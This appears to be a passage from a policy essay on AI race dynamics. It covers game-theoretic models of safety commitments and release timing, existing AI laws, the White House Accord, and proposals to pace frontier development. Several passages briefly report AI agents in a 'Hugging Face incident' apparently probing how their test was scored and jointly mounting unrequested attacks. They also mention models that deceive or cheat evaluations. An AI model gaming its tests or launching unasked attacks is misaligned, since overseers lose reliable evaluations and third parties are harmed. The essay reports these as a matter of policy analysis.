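*p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)*

A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient leaves this boundary at 0.78, the same as without any incentive. If the reward adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.3 from the giver's, the boundary falls to 0.62. In one of the paper's examples, the reward adds 3 and takes away 1.5, and the boundary falls to 0.44. Two developers that reward each other then advance at a speed of 2.5, faster than developers that cut corners.

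Rewarders never become common, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none wins the whole prize from the developer that helped it. But they still do some good by displacing unsafe developers, before safe developers that give no rewards displace the rewarders. In the innovation zone, unsafe developers soon take over again, so rewards do not hold back useful speed.

Sanctions reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards in most of the dilemma zone. Rewards did better only when giving them slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by far more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend strong sanctions where the danger is clearly high from the start, as with new aircraft and medical products, and rewards where nobody yet knows the risk.

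The second recommendation is hard to apply to frontier developers because they would have to help a competitor win a prize they want for themselves. A government could pay for the rewards, but the study covers only rewards between competitors and leaves public ones to later work.

### Punishing only those who promise

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to use sanctions without first measuring the risk. Before a race starts, two developers each decide whether to promise to take precautions in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both promise. After that, a developer can be sanctioned only if it breaks its promise, so one that never promised faces no sanction, however unsafe it is.

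Developers can follow any of five strategies, to which the names below are informal labels:

| Strategy | Makes the promise? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Is safe if the rival also promises, and sanctions a rival that breaks its promise |
| Passive signer | Yes | Is safe if the rival also promises, but never sanctions anyone |
| Cheat | Yes | Always cuts corners |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always cuts corners |
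| Safe non-signer | No | Is always safe |

Enforcers and passive signers cut corners when a rival refuses to promise. That sounds like a flaw, but it protects them. At a setback risk of 0.6, and ignoring any cost of making the agreement, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is an enforcer | Rival is an open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is an enforcer | 51, 51 | 30.8, 30.8 |
| Developer is an open risk-taker | 30.8, 30.8 | 30.8, 30.8 |

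A developer that openly takes risks can no longer earn 61 by racing against a careful rival, because rivals are careful only under an agreement. Making the promise can therefore raise a developer's payoff from 30.8 to 51 and cannot lower it. At a setback risk of 0.1, however, refusing is better, because two developers get 69.3 each without an agreement and still only 51 each with one.

Promising becomes the better choice at a risk of about 0.34, almost exactly where the dilemma zone begins. The two thresholds nearly match because, once nobody can openly exploit a careful rival, a developer deciding whether to promise is comparing the outcome when both developers are safe with the outcome when both are unsafe. The same comparison determines what is best for the group. The scheme therefore avoids over-regulation, because developers have a reason to promise when safety benefits them collectively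 and can stay out without penalty when it does not.

The simulations, which used 100 developers and the same prize and race length as before, mostly followed this logic. Open risk-takers dominated at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers at higher risks. Han and colleagues also ran the model without the option to promise. In that version, sanctions that reduced the punisher's payoff slightly and the target's heavily suppressed risk-taking in much of the innovation zone, while sanctions that reduced both sides' payoffs by 1 left much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Adding the option to promise improved the result in both cases.

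The results were similar when an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, imposed the sanctions. Without promises, a sanction of 0.5 caused less over-regulation than a sanction of 1 but also did less to make the dilemma zone safe.

In *Evolutionary game theory*, a later overview of his research, Han (2023) concluded that AI companies should be able to commit to safety agreements voluntarily, "without repercussion should they choose to opt out".

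### Who knows the risk?

The scheme spares regulators from estimating the risk, but someone still has to learn what it is. In the model, developers learn over many races, some of which end in disaster, by copying competitors that have done better. That might work for products that companies release often and whose failures do limited damage, but it would work badly for a race towards AGI, because that race may happen only once and its worst outcome would leave no survivors to learn from it.

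The voluntary scheme solves the developers' dilemma but does nothing about harm to the public, because developers decide whether to promise based on their own losses. In the previous section's example, where one developer's disaster costs outsiders 3.5 times what a safe developer earns, safety was best for everyone together above a setback risk of 0.10. Developers would still refuse to promise until the risk reached about 0.34.

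More competitors would also make agreement harder. Han and colleagues modelled pairs of developers and expected larger groups to behave in broadly the same way. But if five companies need a unanimous agreement, one refusal would prevent it. If four go ahead without the fifth, they have to be careful while racing a company that is not, the situation the two-developer agreement was designed to avoid.

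### Catching and punishing cheats

A cheat loses little by making a promise, so the scheme depends on what happens after a breach. At a setback risk of 0.6, a cheat earns 61 per round against a passive signer, compared with 51 if it keeps its word. Against an enforcer that can impose a powerful sanction at little loss to itself, the cheat loses the race and earns less than 2. If the sanction takes 1 from each side, the cheat still earns about 22, while the enforcer stops advancing and loses 1. Cheats and enforcers are then about evenly matched, which helps to explain why some cheats survived in the simulations when sanctions were inefficient. The paper suggests damaging an offender's public reputation as one remedy.

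Enforcers in the model notice a breach after a single round, but real companies would probably take longer. A developer that cheats unnoticed finishes the 100-step race in about 67 rounds. With the sanction above, which slows the enforcer much less than the cheat, an enforcer has to discover the breach within about 36 rounds to overtake the cheat. An institution that slows the cheat by the same amount without slowing the careful developer has until about round 50. A penalty imposed after the cheat has won would have to take back some of the prize.

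An institution would also remove the temptation to leave enforcement to others. Passive signers benefit from the protection that enforcers provide without enforcing anything themselves, and an industry made up mostly of passive signers would be easy to cheat. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary legal contracts could enforce safety agreements, whereas they think the Windfall Clause, a proposal for developers to promise in advance to share enormous profits with society, would need substantial new legal arrangements. A contract would specify the penalty, but a company would still need access to its rival's work to prove a breach.

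### A few influential developers

A voluntary scheme might be easier to start because some companies matter more than others. Cimpeanu and colleagues found less unsafe development on networks in which a few developers, known as hubs, had far more rivals than the rest. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear, so they still recommended intervention in short races and in races of unknown length.

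Hubs in short races tended to be safe, probably because their neighbours copy them, so an unsafe hub soon has unsafe rivals and earns less from each of its many races. The effect depended on hubs earning more in total by taking part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit of an unequal network almost vanished.

They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5, this sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. Converting the hubs produced most of the improvement, and converting less connected developers soon added little. At a risk of 0.1, where unsafe development was better for the group, it declined more gradually. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough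 to make everyone safe, even when the group would have gained from taking risks. Recruiting influential developers can therefore cause over-regulation as well.

These results suggest that a safety agreement should begin with the companies that others imitate. They do not show that such an agreement would work, because a company that signs one can go back to cutting corners, which the converted developers could never do. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) listed the combined effect of commitments and networks as a question for future research.

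### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

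The change is consistent with the model. The old pledge did not depend on what rivals did, so it resembled the safe non-signer's strategy. At a setback risk of 0.6, that strategy earns 51 against a careful rival but only 0.6 against a careless one. Enforcers avoid that low payoff by being careful only if their rival has promised to be careful too.

Anthropic's new condition depends on how far ahead the company is, so a close rival could not get Anthropic to pause by offering to pause too. A condition based on the rival's promise would have given competitors a reason to reciprocate.

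The episode also shows a gap in the model, which assumes that developers choose a strategy before the race and cannot withdraw from an agreement halfway through. Anthropic had put the pledge in its own policy, so it could remove it. A company with that freedom can make a promise while precautions are easy to take and drop it when they become hard, without technically breaking it. A binding scheme would need to charge companies for leaving, or at least make them give enough notice for their rivals to adjust.

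### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

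The one-page text asks each company for four things:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

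The vice president said at the accord's launch that the government chose a voluntary approach because it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies presented the accord as a matter of responsibility and trust. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as calling the controls and audits critical to a safe future, whether or not the law requires them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Signing may also have helped the companies avoid stricter rules, but that would not give them a reason to comply after signing.

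The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have held a board committee meeting. Missing a deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

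The deadlines make some breaches easy to spot, such as a company not having an auditor by the end of the year. Whether the auditor is any good will be much harder to tell. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the accord's published terms do not mention sending the reports to rivals, so one signatory may learn little about whether another is keeping its commitments.

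In the commitment model, a commitment without a penalty does not change the incentive to cut corners, because companies that intend to cheat can sign as easily as anyone else. It may still improve safety by making companies look for problems they would want to fix anyway. To deter a company from neglecting safety problems to gain an advantage, the expected penalty would have to be greater than that advantage.

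## The case for binding safety rules on every frontier developer

A company can refuse to join a voluntary safety agreement, or join a weak one, such as the White House Accord, and break it without penalty. Supporters of binding rules want the government to require the same precautions of every frontier developer and punish any that skip them, so that careful companies no longer fall behind careless ones. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). A rule that restrained every developer equally would meet that objection.

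Binding rules can also protect the public when developers would rather take the risk. In the short race from the earlier sections, with a setback risk of 0.2, two developers that cut corners each expect to earn 61.2 per round, compared with 51 if both are safe, so neither wants a safety agreement. But if a disaster causes outsiders a loss of 3.5 times what a safe developer earns, each developer that cuts corners also causes other people an expected loss of 35.7 per round, which reduces the total value of its work to 25.5. A binding rule would lower each developer's expected earnings by about 10 per round and prevent public losses more than three times as large.

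The regulator still has to choose the right precautions, since an overly strict rule would cause the over-regulation described earlier. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor, because any company that escapes it still gains an advantage by being careless.

### Why rivals release too early

Qi's preprint, which its author marks as preliminary and incomplete, models the choice of when to release an AI system. Two companies start work at the same time. Their models improve the longer they work on them, but by less and less, and a better model does less harm to the public. The first company to release gets a larger share of the market. A company that releases at time *t* earns

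*e^(−rt) · q(t) · market share*

where *q(t)* is the quality of its model and *r* is the rate at which it discounts later income. In the main example, *q(t)* = 1 − e^(−t), so quality rises from 0 towards 1. The discount rate is 0.1, and the first company to release gets 70 per cent of the market. The units of time are arbitrary.

A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its model has a quality of 0.91 and further improvement no longer makes up for the wait. With a rival, each company wants to release just before the other, which pushes the date earlier. This stops at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32, because taking 70 per cent of the market with a poor product is then worth the same as taking 30 per cent with a good one at 2.40, and a company no longer gains by going first.

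Qi measures the harm from each model as (1 − *q*)² and subtracts it from the product's value to find the best date for society. That date is 2.64, later than even a monopolist would choose, because a monopolist ignores the harm to others.

A minimum quality standard of about 0.93 would forbid release before 2.64. Neither company could then get ahead by hurrying, and neither would have a reason to wait longer, so both would release at the best time. A tax on harm does less because the reward for being first remains. In Qi's example, the tax moves the release date from 0.38 to 0.78 and closes 54 per cent of the gap in social welfare. It charges the companies for only half of the total harm, but even charging for all of it would move the date only to about 0.87.

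An enforceable agreement between the companies would do nearly as well as the standard in this example. They would agree on a date of 2.40, and welfare would be 0.702 instead of 0.705. The difference grows when more is at stake for the public. If the same harm counted ten times as heavily, the best date for society would move to about 3.3, but the companies would still prefer 2.40, and welfare would be about 13 per cent below its maximum.

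### Weak standards

Qi appears to overstate the damage from having no rules. In the preprint, Qi assumes that both companies release at 0.38 and split the market, earning each 0.153. Either could earn 0.215 by letting the other go first and releasing a better model at 2.40, so one of them should wait. If one does, welfare without regulation is about 0.06, not the −0.59 that Qi reports. This is still far below the 0.705 that the best standard achieves.

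The correction matters more for weak standards, which Qi expects always to help. Suppose a standard allowed release at 0.65, when quality is 0.48. Each company would then gain more from taking half the market than from waiting, so both would release immediately. The public would get two poor products early instead of one, and welfare would fall to about −0.06. In this example, a standard does better than no standard only if it delays release until about 0.74.

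The model also treats quality and safety as the same thing. That is reasonable when the concern is a chatbot giving wrong answers, but an AI system that is better at finding software flaws is both more useful to customers and more dangerous. A standard for such a system would have to test its safeguards directly, since extra development time could make it capable of more harm.

### Waiting periods

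A government could instead make companies wait a fixed period between declaring a model finished and releasing it. Qi argues that this would backfire if companies had to stop improving the model during the wait, just as drug companies cannot reformulate a medicine under review. AI companies would declare their models finished sooner to keep the same release date. With a wait of 0.19, half the time to release in the unregulated race, quality would drop and welfare would fall from −0.59 to −1.14.

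The proof does not support this result. An equal delay reduces the first and second companies' income in the same proportion, so the choice between them does not change. Both companies should finish their models when they otherwise would have and release them later at the same quality. The delay would postpone both the benefits and the harms.

A delay that applied to only some competitors could still have the effect Qi fears. If a company had to wait a month and its rival did not, it would have to freeze its model a month earlier than the rival to reach the market at the same time. That is a reason to apply waiting periods to everyone. Qi also accepts that waiting can improve quality if developers are allowed to keep working on the model, and that a review can be useful if it separates good models from bad ones.

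Since August 2023, China has required companies to register their generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Qi calls this the only working system of pre-release approval and leaves open whether it has made models worse.

### Rules for providers and for the firms that build on them

Many companies pay a provider to use its AI model instead of building their own. A travel agency, for example, might use a provider's model to answer customers' questions about cancelled bookings. A regulator could set safety requirements for the provider, the travel agency or both. Tsoy (2026) models the difference between these options in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using one provider and several competing firms.

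The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm adds safety training of its own. The provider's training helps every firm but suits each one less well than training on the firm's own data. If the provider uses *n* training examples and a firm adds *k*, the firm's overall level of safety is

*k + n^ρ*

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's work carries over to the firm's business.

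Suppose that *ρ* is 0.5, so that 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth as much to each firm as 100 of its own. If the market leads firms to aim for a safety level of 300, each adds 200 examples. A rule that makes the provider use 40,000 examples raises its contribution to 200, but the firms cut theirs to 100 and customers are no safer. The provider would have to use more than 90,000 examples before the final level rose. A rule requiring a final level of 400 would raise safety directly, because firms would have to supply whatever the provider did not.

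Rules on the provider can be worthwhile even when they do not change the final level of safety, because the provider does the work once for everybody. Tsoy finds that providers tend to do too little of this work because the fee negotiations give them only part of the value it creates. As a result, firms do not end up paying for a safer model, even though they would all gain from one. Competition, in contrast, leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

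Both kinds of rule cost money, and a strict enough one would drive the provider out of the market. With subscription fees, the provider stays only if

*m · φ · S ≥ C*

where *m* is the number of firms, *φ* is the provider's bargaining power, *S* is what each firm gains from using the model after paying for accidents and its own safety work, and *C* is what the provider spends on safety. With ten firms, a *φ* of one half and a gain of 40 per firm, the provider can spend up to 200. Extra safety work increases the firms' gains by preventing accidents, but by less each time, while its cost keeps rising at the same rate. A strict rule on the firms reduces *S* instead, until they stop using the model. Subsidies for safety work would avoid this problem at the taxpayer's expense.

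If costly safety rules drove out smaller providers first, large companies would face fewer competitors. This is a common objection to such rules, but having fewer competitors may also slow the race. In Qi's model, more competitors mean earlier releases, because each company that fails to be first gets a smaller share of what remains. Increasing the number of companies from two to five moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.08 in Qi's formula. Qi calls this a conflict between competition policy and safety. A regulator that wanted a slower race would have to accept the higher prices and concentrated power that come with fewer companies.

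Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators detect and punish every violation. The results therefore apply more to chatbots that give bad legal advice than to models that break into other companies' systems.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability spares officials from deciding in advance which precautions are necessary. To find its effect on a short race, one can add the compensation to the model from the earlier sections. If an unsafe developer has to compensate outsiders for the whole harm *d*, competition selects safety when

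*p_r > (3s − 1)/(3s + 2d)*

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a *d* of 3.5, liability lowers this boundary from 0.78 to 0.30. But safety is best for developers and outsiders together above 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.30, developers still cut corners even though they pay for all the damage, because a careless developer can take the whole prize from a careful one. Qi's tax has the same weakness, since it also leaves the reward for arriving first in place.

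Compensation would also be hard to collect, because in this model a disaster destroys everything the developer has gained from the race, so it can pay only if it has other assets. Compulsory insurance would make it pay in advance. At a setback risk of 0.3, an insurer that knew a developer was cutting corners would have to charge about 54 per round to cover the expected harm, which is more than a safe developer earns.

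Insurance premiums reward caution only if insurers can tell which developers are careful and charge them less. Insurers also have little experience of large AI accidents on which to base their prices, and the worst disasters could cost more than any insurer can pay. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than their insurance covers, but the law also limits their total liability. A similar limit for AI would leave the public to bear the largest losses.

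Governments would also have to decide which company pays when a firm's chatbot, running on a provider's model, injures someone. In Tsoy's main model, the firm pays, and the provider makes its AI safer only because it can then charge the firm a higher fee. The results are similar if the provider is liable instead, presumably because the two companies can adjust the fee to share the cost. But adjusting the fee would not help a victim who has no contract with either company if the liable company cannot pay.

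### What existing laws change in a race

The European Union, California and New York all have laws for the most capable general-purpose models, but the laws put very different amounts of pressure on developers.

| Law | Developers with the fullest duties | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering a model in the EU that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
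| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The power to order withdrawal is probably the most important in a short race, because it can deny a developer the prize for winning.

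The EU law is less strict than Qi suggests by treating it as a minimum quality standard. General-purpose models do not need official approval before release, and the law sets no pass mark for them. Qi acknowledges that the EU has had trouble writing precise technical standards and warns that a vague standard may amount to little more than a delay. A developer can also release a model outside the EU first.

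California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, is mainly about disclosure, but it also requires each large developer to write its own safety plan and lets the state fine developers that don't follow theirs. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but a developer can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, which is unlikely to outweigh the value of releasing a leading model first.

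The thresholds can miss dangerous developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could build a frontier model and stay below California's revenue limit. Limits on computing operations are easier to check, but better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Computing limits can also cover more companies than lawmakers intended. By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained more than 30 models above the EU's limit, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Qi cites.

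Rules that apply only at release would also miss harm that occurs during internal use. No check before release would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal tests. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The voluntary White House Accord also covers monitoring models during training (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

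Federal law may eventually replace some of the state rules. In June 2026, members of both parties released a draft that would create national rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). National rules would be simpler for companies to follow, but they would weaken protection if they were less demanding than the state laws they replaced.

### Hassabis's standards body

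In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct way to control releases. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the body's board, and the industry would provide most of its funding.

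The body would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. This requirement would resemble the minimum standard in Qi's model. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

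Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests, which the body would update regularly. This avoids some of the problems with thresholds based on revenue or computing power, since a cheap but very capable model would count. Models that scored below the threshold would be exempt, so most start-ups and universities would have no compliance costs. Open models, which anyone can download, would have to meet the same requirements as closed ones.

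Any fixed test gives developers an incentive to train their models to pass it without making them safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every three months and eventually using secret tests that developers did not help write. The tests would also have to be kept secret from the models, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. In the early stages, the body would depend on the companies for both money and advice on the tests, which could make it reluctant to fail an important model.

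Other leading developers welcomed the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested an agency like the one that regulates American aviation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. One would expect this from companies that would accept restraint if it also applied to their rivals. But leading companies could also benefit from rules that newer competitors find expensive to meet, so their support does not prove that the rules would serve the public.

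Developers in other countries have less clear reasons to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the American market is the only incentive in the plan, and that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries. A Chinese developer that sold mainly at home could ignore the American tests and keep any speed it gained.

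### Federal review before release

The US government already reviews some models before release, but only if their developers agree. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing because he worried about slowing American companies, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval.

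The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the review was for models that greatly advanced this ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version. He also said the shorter review period would let companies comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. This makes the review easier to accept, but a review that never delays a release cannot stop developers from rushing releases to beat their competitors.

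In August, officials settled the details of the review and exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption saves small developers some money, but a model's price is a poor guide to its danger, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The White House had still not published the plan in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies outside the process therefore could not check whether their rivals were getting the same treatment.

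Voluntary review has not always left companies much choice. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed the wide release of new models under pressure from the administration, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Hassabis said that handling each case separately was unsustainable. Interviewed for CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government punish companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. His concern about government power also supports one argument for binding rules, which is that a published law with the same test for everyone would give officials less room to favour one competitor over another.

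A bill in Congress would make the review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 if necessary. Developers would then generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

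If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from endless delays, but the rule works only if the agency can finish its reviews on time. The danger is greatest when several companies submit models at about the same time, which is likely in a close race. An overworked NSA might then let some models through without a full review, and companies that had followed its recommendations would lose time to competitors that received none.

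## The case for agreed limits on the pace of development

Most of the rules in the previous section apply to one model at a time. A developer tests a model, fixes the problems it finds and releases it, while its researchers work on the next one. Supporters of pacing think these rules could fail even if every developer complied, because capabilities may grow faster than researchers can learn to control them. Pacing means deliberately slowing that growth without stopping it. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, so supporters want the leading developers to slow down together.

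### When safety work falls behind

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the non-profit METR that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles about every four months. Suppose, for illustration, that safety researchers need six months to learn how to handle each doubling. After a year, capabilities have doubled three times and safety work has dealt with two of those doublings. After two years, the figures are six and four, so the gap has grown from one doubling to two. If developers slowed to one doubling every six months, the gap would stop growing, and capabilities would still increase fourfold each year instead of eightfold.

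A test before release cannot close this kind of gap. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a regulator can only block it or lower the standard. Even if the model is blocked, the developer can still use it internally, perhaps to build a more capable one.

Frontier developers already use AI in their research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, a model could design and train its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It fears that small flaws in today's models could grow as each generation builds the next. It also accepts that progress may level off, in which case limits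 on pace would achieve little.

Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If it stopped alone, the main effect would be to put another company ahead. Felstead, a researcher on AI and competition law, points to a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

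### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that has collected 1,171 signatures. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical tools and rules.

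The signatories include some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer.
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.
- Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing AI development, and they said that the tools for doing so did not exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to slow the race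 together to survive.

The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure to race, but weaker evidence that the companies would accept limits, because signing it did not commit them to anything.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond the statement and called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a large group of agents could work together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of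 dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. His argument therefore supports delay only if companies move effort into safety during it.

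He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

| Step | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but outsiders could see whether a company keeps its safety commitments | Independent organisations with access like an employee's |
| Coordination among companies in democratic countries | Development without agreed safeguards, and the rate of unchecked progress | Embedded evaluators, with government support |
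| Coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments | Development in each country, as far as the governments can agree | Inspectors or some other system that both sides accept |

Companies could set the limits in several ways. Lawyers at Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint. Once a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to meet agreed safety standards before developing or deploying it further. They report that Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

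These limits differ in how well they would work and how easily anyone could check them. A cap on computing power would be fairly easy to check but, like the thresholds in existing laws, would not account for better training methods. A limit on AI doing AI research would deal directly with the process Amodei fears most. It would be hard to enforce, though, because engineers use AI tools all day and an inspector would have to decide which uses count. A checkpoint would avoid both problems but would rely on tests that a model might be able to cheat.

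Agreements between governments also vary in difficulty. A hotline for reporting incidents requires little trust, and Amodei later welcomed the one the United States and China arranged in September. Shared safety standards would require more, since each government would want to know whether the other was applying them. A limit on training would be harder still, because a government that complied while its rival cheated could lose its lead. Amodei wanted to keep American controls on chip exports during any negotiations. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump at first rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

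The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. The American companies are under one government, which could limit all of them without waiting for a treaty. How much this would help depends on how far ahead of foreign competitors the American companies are, which the next section discusses.

### From voluntary steps to legislation

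Amodei always regarded regulation as the most effective way to control the pace, because it would cover companies that refused to cooperate. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November, he outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
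- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and audit developers. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement and keep people involved in AI development.
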